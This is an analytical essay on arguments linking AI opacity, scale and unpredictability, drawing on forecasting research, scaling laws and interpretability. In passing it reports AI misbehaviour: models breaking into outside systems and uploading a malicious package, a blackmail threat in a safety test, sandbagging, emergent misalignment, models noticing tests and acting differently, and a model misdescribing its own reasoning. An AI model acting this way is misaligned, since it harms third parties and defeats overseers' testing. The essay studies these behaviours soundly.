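# Common faulty inferences linking opacity, scale and unpredictability in public arguments about AI risk

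## What do people mean when they say that nobody understands, predicts or controls AI?

Public arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often start by saying that nobody understands AI systems, or that the systems keep getting bigger, and conclude that nobody can predict or control what they will do. The best-known example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model (a program that produces text). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute later counted 31,810 signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

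Two phrases from the letter have remained in use. One describes digital minds that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The other describes a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Each phrase combines several claims. "Ever-larger" is about size, though the letter does not specify the size of what. "Black-box" is about opacity, meaning that people cannot see how the model gets from a question to an answer. "Unpredictable" is about forecasting, but the letter does not specify what cannot be forecast. "Emergent" is a technical word for abilities that small models lack and large ones have, and many readers take it to imply "sudden". "Control" is about what people can do to the system, regardless of what they know about it.

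Outside AI, a system can easily have one of these properties without the others. The equations of a double pendulum fit on a few lines, yet nobody can tell where it will be a minute after its release. Nobody controls the tides, but harbour masters print tide tables years ahead. Riders controlled horses for thousands of years without knowing how a horse's brain works. A telephone directory is very large but not opaque. So anyone who argues from size to opacity, or from opacity to lack of control, needs to give a reason for the step. The letter is a short appeal and gives hardly any such reasons. Much of its argument rests on the principle that developers should build powerful systems only once people can be confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. A person could accept that principle while thinking that a fair amount about AI is predictable.

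In June 2025, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* linked opacity, size and danger under the headline "The scariest AI reality". It began by saying of AI models that "the companies building them don't know exactly why or how they work". It attributed this to size, citing "the sheer inhuman number of variables" behind each choice of the next word. It then described a worry, which it attributed to researchers at the big companies, that models could go rogue because people do not fully understand them. Axios also reported the companies' answer that one need not fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. That answer is also a general claim about understanding and control, and it needs as much support as the worry does.

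The 2023 wording was still in use in the summer of 2026. Sanders (2026), a US senator from Vermont, wrote on August 10 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they were pouring money into "a technology that nobody can fully understand, predict or control". By September 3 he was proposing an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Unlike the 2023 letter, the August letter is mostly about events: an OpenAI model that had broken into another company's computers, similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to create new viruses. An argument based on the break-ins could hold even if the claim that nobody can fully understand AI were wrong.

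It is true that nobody can *fully* understand, predict or control AI, but the same is true of a dog, a child or a national economy, so we learn little about AI in particular from the claim. Without any qualifier, the claim is false, since developers steer their models every day. A claim worth arguing about would fall between these two, and would depend on how much control a given use requires. "Control" also has more than one sense. For Sanders, a company lost control when its model broke into someone else's computers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. A break-in that engineers discover and stop is a loss of control in Sanders's sense, but at most a warning of one in the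 report's sense.

### How training produces a model

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It does this through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the results, puts them through a fixed function and passes them on. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters, and a single one, such as 0.037, means little on its own.

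At the start the parameters are random and so are the model's guesses. Suppose the training text contains "The capital of France is Paris", and after the first five words the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001. The training software turns this into an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability, which here is about 6.9. Had the model given "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the error would have been about 0.1. Calculus then yields, for every parameter, the slope of the error: how much the error would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The software moves each parameter a small step the other way:

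new value = old value − (step size × slope)

Then it does the same with the next piece of text. Bengio and colleagues describe training runs over billions or trillions of examples, which take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. After this "pre-training", the developers adjust the parameters further by showing the model good answers to imitate, rewarding replies that people prefer, or rewarding solutions that a computer can check, such as a correct piece of mathematics.

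Nobody writes down how a model should add two numbers or recognise a joke. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Developers know the layout of the layers, the formula for the error and the rule for changing the parameters, and they can read the value of every parameter. They mostly lack a description, in terms a person could use, of the method those parameters together carry out. This lack is called opacity. It is separate from secrecy, because publishing everything a company might hide, such as its training data, would leave the model just as opaque.

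*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. The model had not memorised the sum or used the method children learn at school, and no engineer had designed the method it did use. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method, with the carried 1. That explanation did not match what the model had done, and the researchers found the actual method only by tracing the computation.

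This kind of work is called interpretability. It shows that opacity is a matter of degree, but much remained to be done in March 2025. Anthropic reported that the tracing captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

People in the field disagree about whether this justifies saying that "nobody understands" the models, largely because they disagree about what "understand" means. The opening post of the forum discussion *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* bases the phrase on the gap just described, that researchers know how training behaves but not which algorithms the trained model runs. The poster suspected that the public still pictures ordinary software, where a programmer put in each function on purpose. One commenter replied that if understanding means having a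 simple diagram with labelled parts, then nobody understands the weather, rocket exhaust or other people's brains either, yet people forecast the weather and steer rockets. The commenter added that knowledge of the training alone supports predictions; for instance, models that play chess well have had a lot of chess in their training data.

That reply answers the claim that nobody understands AI if "understand" is meant in its loosest sense. It is weaker as reassurance, because whether each item on the list is safe depends on facts specific to that item. Another participant observed that a poorly understood medicine endangers only the people who take it, while the danger from a system smarter than its makers might not be limited in that way.

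### Four things one might fail to predict

The claim that AI is unpredictable is incomplete unless the speaker specifies what nobody can predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predicting AI as a research field, covers a range from one user's query to the state of all AI several years ahead. Four points on that range often come up in public argument: a single output, the rate of a behaviour, the abilities of the next model, and the eventual outcome.

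Usually nobody can predict a single output, the exact reply to one prompt, word for word. This is partly by design. The software normally picks each next word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Often this does no harm. Someone who asks for a marketing speech wants fresh wording, and only needs to know in advance that the speech will be persuasive and inoffensive.

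*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as the forecast. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use after release. When a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous model, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

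The method also badly underestimated one form of cheating by GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 categories, it was no more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The method therefore gives a company with access to its own records useful but rough forecasts of how a model will behave in ordinary chat.

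Very rare behaviours need another approach, since a test of ordinary size may contain no examples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to trigger a given bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular pattern as the number of queries grew, and they extended that pattern to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Neither study required predicting the wording of a reply.

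A user who knows an AI system's average success rate may still be unable to predict whether it will work in a particular case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, while two fail in no simple pattern. A passenger about to travel through foggy mountains can judge the systems with a clear weakness beforehand, but knows only the average for the two without a pattern.

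Predicting the abilities of the next model is a separate problem, because that model does not exist yet. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that a model's average error on a broad range of text falls along a smooth curve as developers scale up training, a regularity known as a scaling law, but that its specific abilities are much harder to predict. Researchers disagree about how much harder, and about whether some abilities appear without warning.

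The eventual outcome is what happens to people, such as who loses work, whether someone uses a model to build a weapon, and whether humans stay in charge. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and call the range plausible without picking one. Even perfect knowledge of a model's inner workings would not be enough to predict what happens to people, because that also depends on laws, prices, rivals and users' plans.

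Life insurers are used to these distinctions. They cannot predict when a particular customer will die, but they can predict quite accurately how many of 100,000 forty-year-olds will die this year. That forecast does not tell them how long people will live in 2100. People confuse these kinds of prediction when they draw conclusions about the future of humanity from the surprising wording of a chatbot's reply, or when they take a good forecast of misbehaviour in chats as assurance that the next generation of models will not behave in surprising ways.

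### What a model can do and what it tends to do

"AI can deceive people" might mean that a model is able to deceive people or that it does deceive them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. "Disposition" is an older word for a propensity.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one sex or age group. It could produce the best assignment but regularly fails to. More skill would not fix this, because the fault lies in the system's bias.

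The researchers also show why capabilities and dispositions need different measurements. More of a capability normally helps. In the standard model from psychological testing, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A disposition, however, can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose someone must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious person takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, and both do worse than someone who takes the second. The researchers therefore model a disposition by multiplying two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, so that the result is highest between the limits. In tests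 on six families of language models, capabilities and dispositions together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The size of the gain in everyday use is less certain, because the researchers used instructions to push the models towards extremes and wrote easy questions to keep skill from affecting the results.

Capabilities and dispositions also require different evidence. One success establishes a capability, but a hundred failures do not rule it out, because the testers may have asked badly or the model may have performed below its ability, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging. A disposition is a tendency to do something with some frequency in certain circumstances. When a model breaks into a company's computers, as in the cases Sanders cited, this shows that it can, but one case does not establish how often it would do so or under what conditions.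 The *Behind the Curtain* column infers a disposition from evidence of a capability. During a safety test, Anthropic gave Claude access to fictional emails, and the model threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair. The column concludes that the machine "went rogue and malicious". The test showed that the model could produce such a threat and did so in that setting, but not that it had a general tendency to do so.

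### Which mistakes matter

An argument that runs some of these things together contains a mistake, but the mistake may cost it everything or almost nothing. To find out which, one can write the argument down as premises and a conclusion, including any premise the speaker left unsaid. Then one replaces the false premise with the nearest true one and checks whether the conclusion still follows, and how strongly. Here is an argument about medicine:

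1. Bacteria cause colds.
2. Antibiotics kill bacteria.
3. So an antibiotic will cure this cold.

Premise 1 is false, since viruses cause colds. With the true premise in its place, nothing supports the conclusion any more. This is an undermining error. Now take a neighbour who reasons in the other direction:

1. Bacteria cause colds.
2. Those bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics.
3. So an antibiotic will not cure this cold.

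The neighbour believes the same falsehood about colds and has added another. But the nearest true premises, that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics do not act on viruses, support the conclusion at least as firmly. The neighbour has made a misstating error, because the stated reason was wrong but a similar, sound one was available.

Many inferences are wrong as stated but support a weaker conclusion. For example, "Antibiotics upset the stomach, so this course will upset yours" is wrong because antibiotics only sometimes upset the stomach. We can still conclude that this course may upset yours, which is enough for some decisions.

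The procedure is weakest in its use of the word "nearest", because a friendly reader with enough freedom can rescue any argument by swapping in a better one. A fair replacement stays on the same subject, plays the same role in the argument, is supported by evidence and does not assume the conclusion. If a defender has to bring in a new body of facts, the result is a new argument, which may be good but does not vindicate the old one. Reasonable people will sometimes disagree about which replacements are fair.

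Much of the task of evaluating these arguments is identifying their unstated premises so that they can be checked. "Nobody can explain how the model works, so nobody can predict what it will do" depends on the premise that people can predict only what they can explain. "We don't understand the weather either, and we still fly" depends on the premise that AI resembles the weather in whatever respects make flying safe.

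Refuting an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. Pointing out that bacteria do not cause colds refutes the neighbour's argument about resistance, but it does not show that antibiotics cure colds. Similarly, a pause in AI development could be right even if every adjective in the 2023 letter were wrong, perhaps because of the break-ins that Sanders listed. It could also be a mistake even if every adjective were correct, for example if the training moved to countries that did not take part.

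## If nobody can explain how a model works, can anyone predict what it will do?

Many writers on AI expect surprises from AI systems because the systems are opaque. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, write that "the behavior of opaque systems cannot be as reliably predicted". They imagine a system that security services use to detect threats, which flags an unarmed person. Because the system is opaque, its users may not know which mistakes it is prone to, so they cannot avoid using it in the situations that cause them. The error does little harm if a person checks each alert, but it could kill someone if the system is part of a weapon that fires by itself.

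Wood and Rebera claim that opaque systems are *less* predictable than others. In public arguments, people usually make the stronger claim that opaque systems can't be predicted at all, which depends on the premise that people can predict only what they can explain. That premise is easiest to test on a model that already exists, since one that nobody has trained yet is a harder case.

### Explanation and prediction come apart

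The logistic map is a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to each result. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. The rule has no hidden parts, but small errors in the starting number can grow quickly. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting number as 0.3 when it is really 0.300001. After ten steps the forecast is still right to within a thousandth, but after 20 steps the forecast is 0.94 and the true value is 0.03.

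The error roughly doubles at each step, so after 20 steps it is about a million times larger. Writing x as sin²θ shows why. Then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles θ and any error in it. A measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten steps. Physical objects can behave the same way. AI Impacts, a research organisation, calculates that in pinball the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom is as large as the disks the ball hits.

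Some forecasts about the logistic map are still very good. From almost any starting point, about 20% of the sequence's steps fall below 0.1 in the long run, so someone can give that percentage with confidence without knowing where the sequence will be at step 50.

People often predict things they can't explain. A commuter may know that the 8.15 train runs late on Mondays without knowing why, and doctors prescribe some medicines even though nobody knows how they work. Researchers have tried to predict what a language model will do using only the record of what it got right and wrong.

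*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a simple program could predict which exam questions a model would answer correctly. The researchers trained 12 predictors for each of 41 models, using the models' results on a large set of difficult questions. Each predictor received the wording of a question, converted into a list of numbers, but had no access to the model's answer or internals. The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen question the model got right as a likelier success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

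Most of the predictors did little better than guessing, and the best scored near 0.7. They did worse on a different set of questions. For users who need error rates well below 5%, the predictors could clear almost no questions as safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier test in which people, too, barely beat chance at predicting when GPT-4 would succeed.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) got better results by describing the questions better. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, or coping with an unusual format or topic. A language model rated 16,108 questions on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. An AI system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and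 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one can predict that the system will fail and explain why: the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2.

A standard statistical method, given only these ratings and one for how hard the answer is to guess, reached an average AUROC of 0.84 across 15 models. It reached 0.81 on kinds of task held back from its training and 0.75 on entire test collections held back in the same way. Its percentages were also accurate, so when it gave a 70% chance of success, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Some of the advantage over the PredictaBoard results comes from the choice of questions, since predictors that used only the wording also scored about 0.8 on this set. The ratings helped more on unfamiliar tasks, where the wording-only predictors fell to 0.74.

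The work has since appeared in the journal *Nature*. *ADeLe*, a summary from Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. GPT-4o answered 71% of the researchers' questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time, which makes the 88% less impressive than it sounds. On unfamiliar test collections, the forecasts' accuracy also fell most for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and now include the strongest models.

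In a sense the scales explain a model's failures, as a teacher explains a pupil's exam result by saying the pupil is weak at algebra. They don't describe the model's computation. The forecasts are far from perfect, but they are good enough to refute the premise that people can predict only what they can explain.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A released model usually gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, even though its parameters stay the same until the developer changes them. People may take this as a sign that something uncontrolled is going on inside.

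The variation between replies comes mostly from software outside the network that picks each word at random. Each chosen word is added to the model's input for the next step, so one different word early on can lead to an entirely different reply.

Developers can turn the random choice off by having the software always take the most probable word. Even then the replies may differ, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The chips that run language models add up thousands of numbers, in an order that can depend on how many other requests they are handling. When two words are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one is chosen. Replies also change when a web search returns new results,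 or when the company edits the instructions it places before each conversation.

Engineers understand well why a model's replies vary, so the variation is not evidence of opacity. Individual replies can also vary while the rate of bad ones stays very stable. If the model has a 2% chance of giving a bad reply to some prompt, 10,000 independent draws will contain about 200 bad replies, and 95 times out of 100 the number will be between 173 and 227. The rate is stable because the model's fixed parameters give the same probabilities each time, apart from rounding.

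Models behave less regularly in real use, because people's questions change. Williams and colleagues, whose ChatGPT forecasts were discussed earlier, found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI may have caused some of that variation, since it also adjusted the models' instructions during those months.

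### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Random sampling lets testers measure a danger before it causes harm. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still answer it on another try. If a tester sends the same request 1,000 times and gets two dangerous answers, the estimated probability of a dangerous answer is 0.2%. The chance of at least one dangerous answer grows with the number of users. If 10,000 people each send a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%.

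Jones and colleagues used these probabilities to forecast beyond their tests. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a probability of 10^−4 and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most dangerous of 10,000 requests should then have a probability of 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1 in 50. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate flood risk, gives reasons to expect this kind of pattern in many cases.

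Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without the method they could have learned nothing from a sample of 900 about a request that occurs once in 90,000. They acknowledge two weaknesses. The method fits its line to only the ten highest probabilities, so a few unusual requests can skew the forecast, and they tested it only where the later requests came from the same source as the earlier ones.

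Three papers from 2026 extended these measurements. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found prompts for which a harmful reply appears only after 10,000 or more attempts, and it estimates such probabilities with less computation by steering the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Both methods need access to the inside of the model, but nobody has to explain what is found there. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources under a specified mix of prompts.

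Knowing how often a failure will occur is different from knowing what it will look like. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) tested methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers could study it before release. The behaviours were simple enough for a text search to detect, such as profanity. Even so, none of the methods was both efficient and true to how the behaviour would really occur.

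Most developers still rely at least partly on ordinary testing, in which they run many tests and count the failures. If 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, developers can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. To calculate this limit, let p be the true failure rate, so that the chance of passing n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make that result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

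A billion uses at that rate would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could be zero, since 3/n is only an upper limit. Lowering that limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of only a factor of 1.5 for its forecasts, but adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing such a failure.

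### When use stops resembling the tests

The 3/n limit also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and no number of tests makes up for it. Engineers who tested a steel beam only in summer could build up a perfect record and have no warning of what would happen in winter. If they knew that some steels turn brittle in the cold, and why, they could forecast the fracture without ever having seen one. This suggests a much better argument from opacity:

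1. A record of tests supports forecasts only for conditions like those of the tests.
2. People will use AI models in conditions unlike the tests.
3. To forecast what happens there, one must know enough about how a model works to say what will carry over.
4. Nobody knows enough about today's models to do that.
5. So nobody can reliably forecast what they will do in those conditions.

Premise 2 is true, but some shifts matter little. Williams and colleagues measured one such shift by forecasting each new model's behaviour from conversations people had held with its predecessor. For GPT-5.4, they found that using the older conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. Most of their largest errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce the software around the model closely enough. When they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, held with much older models,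 the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. So for ordinary chat, forecasts based on past conversations held up fairly well under a moderate shift, without any knowledge of how the model works. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same when a model gains new capabilities, such as access to new tools.

A much worse failure of foresight came from an experiment in which the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for code and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time. But it also began to say that AI should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi ideology and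 suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. On a set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers selected, so it does not measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary conversation. There is much stronger evidence that the effect exists. It has appeared in several models and with other training material, including bad medical advice and lists of numbers with sinister associations. It did not appear when the extra training used secure code, and it largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a class on computer security.

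After the first results on emergent misalignment came out, some people on Twitter called them obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary from that time, quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers, as answering that before publishing, the team had surveyed researchers who did not know the results, and that those surveyed had not expected them. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Evans called the survey small and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. A small survey is weak evidence, but it is better evidence than people's memories of what they would have said.

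This case supports premise 3. The team had the original model's record, which was clean, and knew all 6,000 new examples. Knowing the training data may be enough to predict that a model will play chess well, but here the data alone would have suggested a model that was bad at writing code and otherwise unchanged.

An account of the mechanism might have led to better predictions. Evans tentatively suggests that a chatbot's replies come from a character, the helpful assistant, and that the extra training changed this character. A character who is malicious only when writing Python and kind in everything else would be very odd, so training more easily produces a generally malicious one. If this is right, the effect should also fade when the user asks for insecure code, since the assistant is then doing nothing malicious. But Evans offered this explanation after the results were known and does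 not consider it complete. There is also some evidence from inside the models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on reading a question before the extra training could be used to predict how misaligned its answers to that question would be afterwards.

This example supports only a limited conclusion, because once the new model existed, eight questions were enough to reveal the problem without any theory. A developer who tests widely after every change could catch such problems without understanding them. That is sound advice, but developers do not always manage to follow it. Anthropic trains some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff can measure what a model could do without safeguards. According to Evans, these models turned out to have some unintended malicious tendencies, and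 staff had been using them without noticing. Evans thinks that training them to help with harmful requests probably caused this.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Wide testing has a further problem if the model can recognise a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests, and mistook only 5.38% of those from real conversations for tests. The tests were often recognisable from their format, for instance an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

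A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or behave differently as a result. But in tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The researchers' automated graders also judged that this thought had affected the model's behavior more often in those tests than in simulated conversations. OpenAI's system card for the more recent GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew it was under evaluation, according to extracts that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz published that month.

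If a model, unlike a steel beam, can recognise a test and behaves better during one, then 10,000 tests without a failure are evidence of a low failure rate only in situations that look like tests. More tests of the same kind would not show how often the model fails elsewhere.

Part of the remedy is to make the tests look like real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reply to real conversations that they had cut off partway, it classed 5.1% of the results as tests, about the same as for real use. This makes it harder for a model to behave differently when tested, and it requires no insight into the model's workings. Realistic tests are harder to build for a model that acts on other computers, because letting an untested model loose on real systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to prevent. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the replies of those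 systems. With enough background material, another model could no longer tell the imitation from the real thing. That result came from programming work by OpenAI's own staff, and other kinds of work may be harder to imitate.

Models have also treated the real world as a test. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in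 these cases.

These break-ins are not proof that opaque models are unpredictable. Much of what happened was predictable, because the testers had asked the models to attack computers. The testers were also wrong about their own network, which was not opaque. They apparently had not foreseen how the models would act when told "this is a simulation" but shown signs that it was not. They could have measured this disposition by planting such signs in a sealed environment, but they would first have had to think of doing so. An account of what leads models to treat a situation as real might have prompted the idea, just as knowing that some steel turns brittle in the cold prompts an engineer to test it at low temperatures.

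### Weather forecasts and human behaviour

Meteorologists know the equations that govern moving air very well, so the weather is a poor example for the common reply that people forecast it, and one another, without knowing the full mechanism. The equations let meteorologists warn a town about a kind of storm that has never hit it before. Their forecasts are limited because they cannot measure the present state of the atmosphere precisely enough, and small errors grow, as they do in the logistic map. The situation is nearly the opposite with language models, because engineers can read the state of the system to the last digit but lack short, general laws for how it behaves.

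Nobody can predict what a bus driver will do by examining the driver's brain cells, yet passengers get on the bus. They rely on a long record of very many people whose brains work in broadly similar ways, and on a licence test that samples the skills the job needs. They also rely on drivers' mistakes being mostly independent, so that when one driver makes a mistake, the city's other drivers are unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

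AI models have a shorter track record than people, because a new one arrives every few months. Research on emergent misalignment also shows that a little extra training can change a model's behavior in ways that would be bizarre in a person. Copies of a model share the same parameters, so a prompt that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail too. However, a company can put the same question to a model a million times before using it, which no employer can do with a driver.

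The reply therefore refutes the claim that prediction requires a full account of mechanism, but it does not show that a record alone is enough. In both examples people also know something that carries over to new situations, namely physical laws in one case and a common human nature in the other. Premise 3 of the better argument should therefore be read as the claim that forecasts beyond the record require some knowledge of what stays the same. An account of mechanism is one source of that knowledge, though not the only possible one.

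### Whether the mistake matters

The usual inference from opacity to unpredictability rests on the false premise that people can predict only what they can explain. No true premise close to it supports the conclusion that nobody can predict what a model will do. Developers can forecast the rates of many common behaviours in ordinary chat to within about a factor of two.

When the conclusion is narrower, the argument's only error is that it misstates a premise. The nearest true premise is that, unless we know something about what carries over from past tests to future use, a forecast is only as good as the similarity between them. Together with the 3/n limit, this supports the conclusion that developers cannot at present give well-founded assurances about extremely rare failures, or about a model's behaviour in circumstances very unlike any in its record. It also supports Wood and Rebera's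 comparative claim. Many people who say that AI is unpredictable are worried about these cases, because a single failure might do great harm. However, the lack of an assurance is not evidence that the failure will happen, and anyone who argues that it is likely needs further reasons.

Reassuring arguments based on a good record need the same correction. Passing every test supports a forecast about use that resembles the tests. A bank that replaces a customer-service chatbot with its successor, for the same customers and the same questions, can rely on such a record to a considerable extent. If the bank then lets the chatbot move money, it has very little relevant evidence, however many questions the chatbot has answered well.

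## Do new abilities appear without warning as models grow?

Forecasts of an untrained model's abilities have to be based on smaller or older models. The 2023 pause letter's phrase about "emergent capabilities" suggests that such forecasts fail, and that larger models will have abilities their developers did not expect. If that were generally true, a developer might find out only after training that a new model could help someone design a virus. Scaling laws forecast a larger model's average error quite well, but people disagree about how much this tells us about its abilities.

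### What scaling laws predict

The most widely used scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error on text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to more than 400 models and popularised it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

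E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. It is above zero because even a perfect reader cannot know whether "She ordered a" will continue with "coffee" or "taxi". A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from having a limited amount of text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates that depend on α and β. Researchers find all five constants by fitting the formula to the results of training runs.

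Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were about 1.69 for E, 406 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, the three terms are 1.69, 0.35 and 0.54, for a loss of 2.58. Making both the model and the text ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much training compute and lowers the loss to 2.13. Another tenfold increase in both lowers it to 1.91. The typical probability given to the word that actually comes next rises from about 8% in the first model to 12% in the second and 15% in the third.

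Researchers agree more about the shape of the curve than about the constants. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed over 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the results. The formula also doesn't cover abilities, so nobody can tell from a loss of 1.91 alone whether a model can translate a poem or fix a program.

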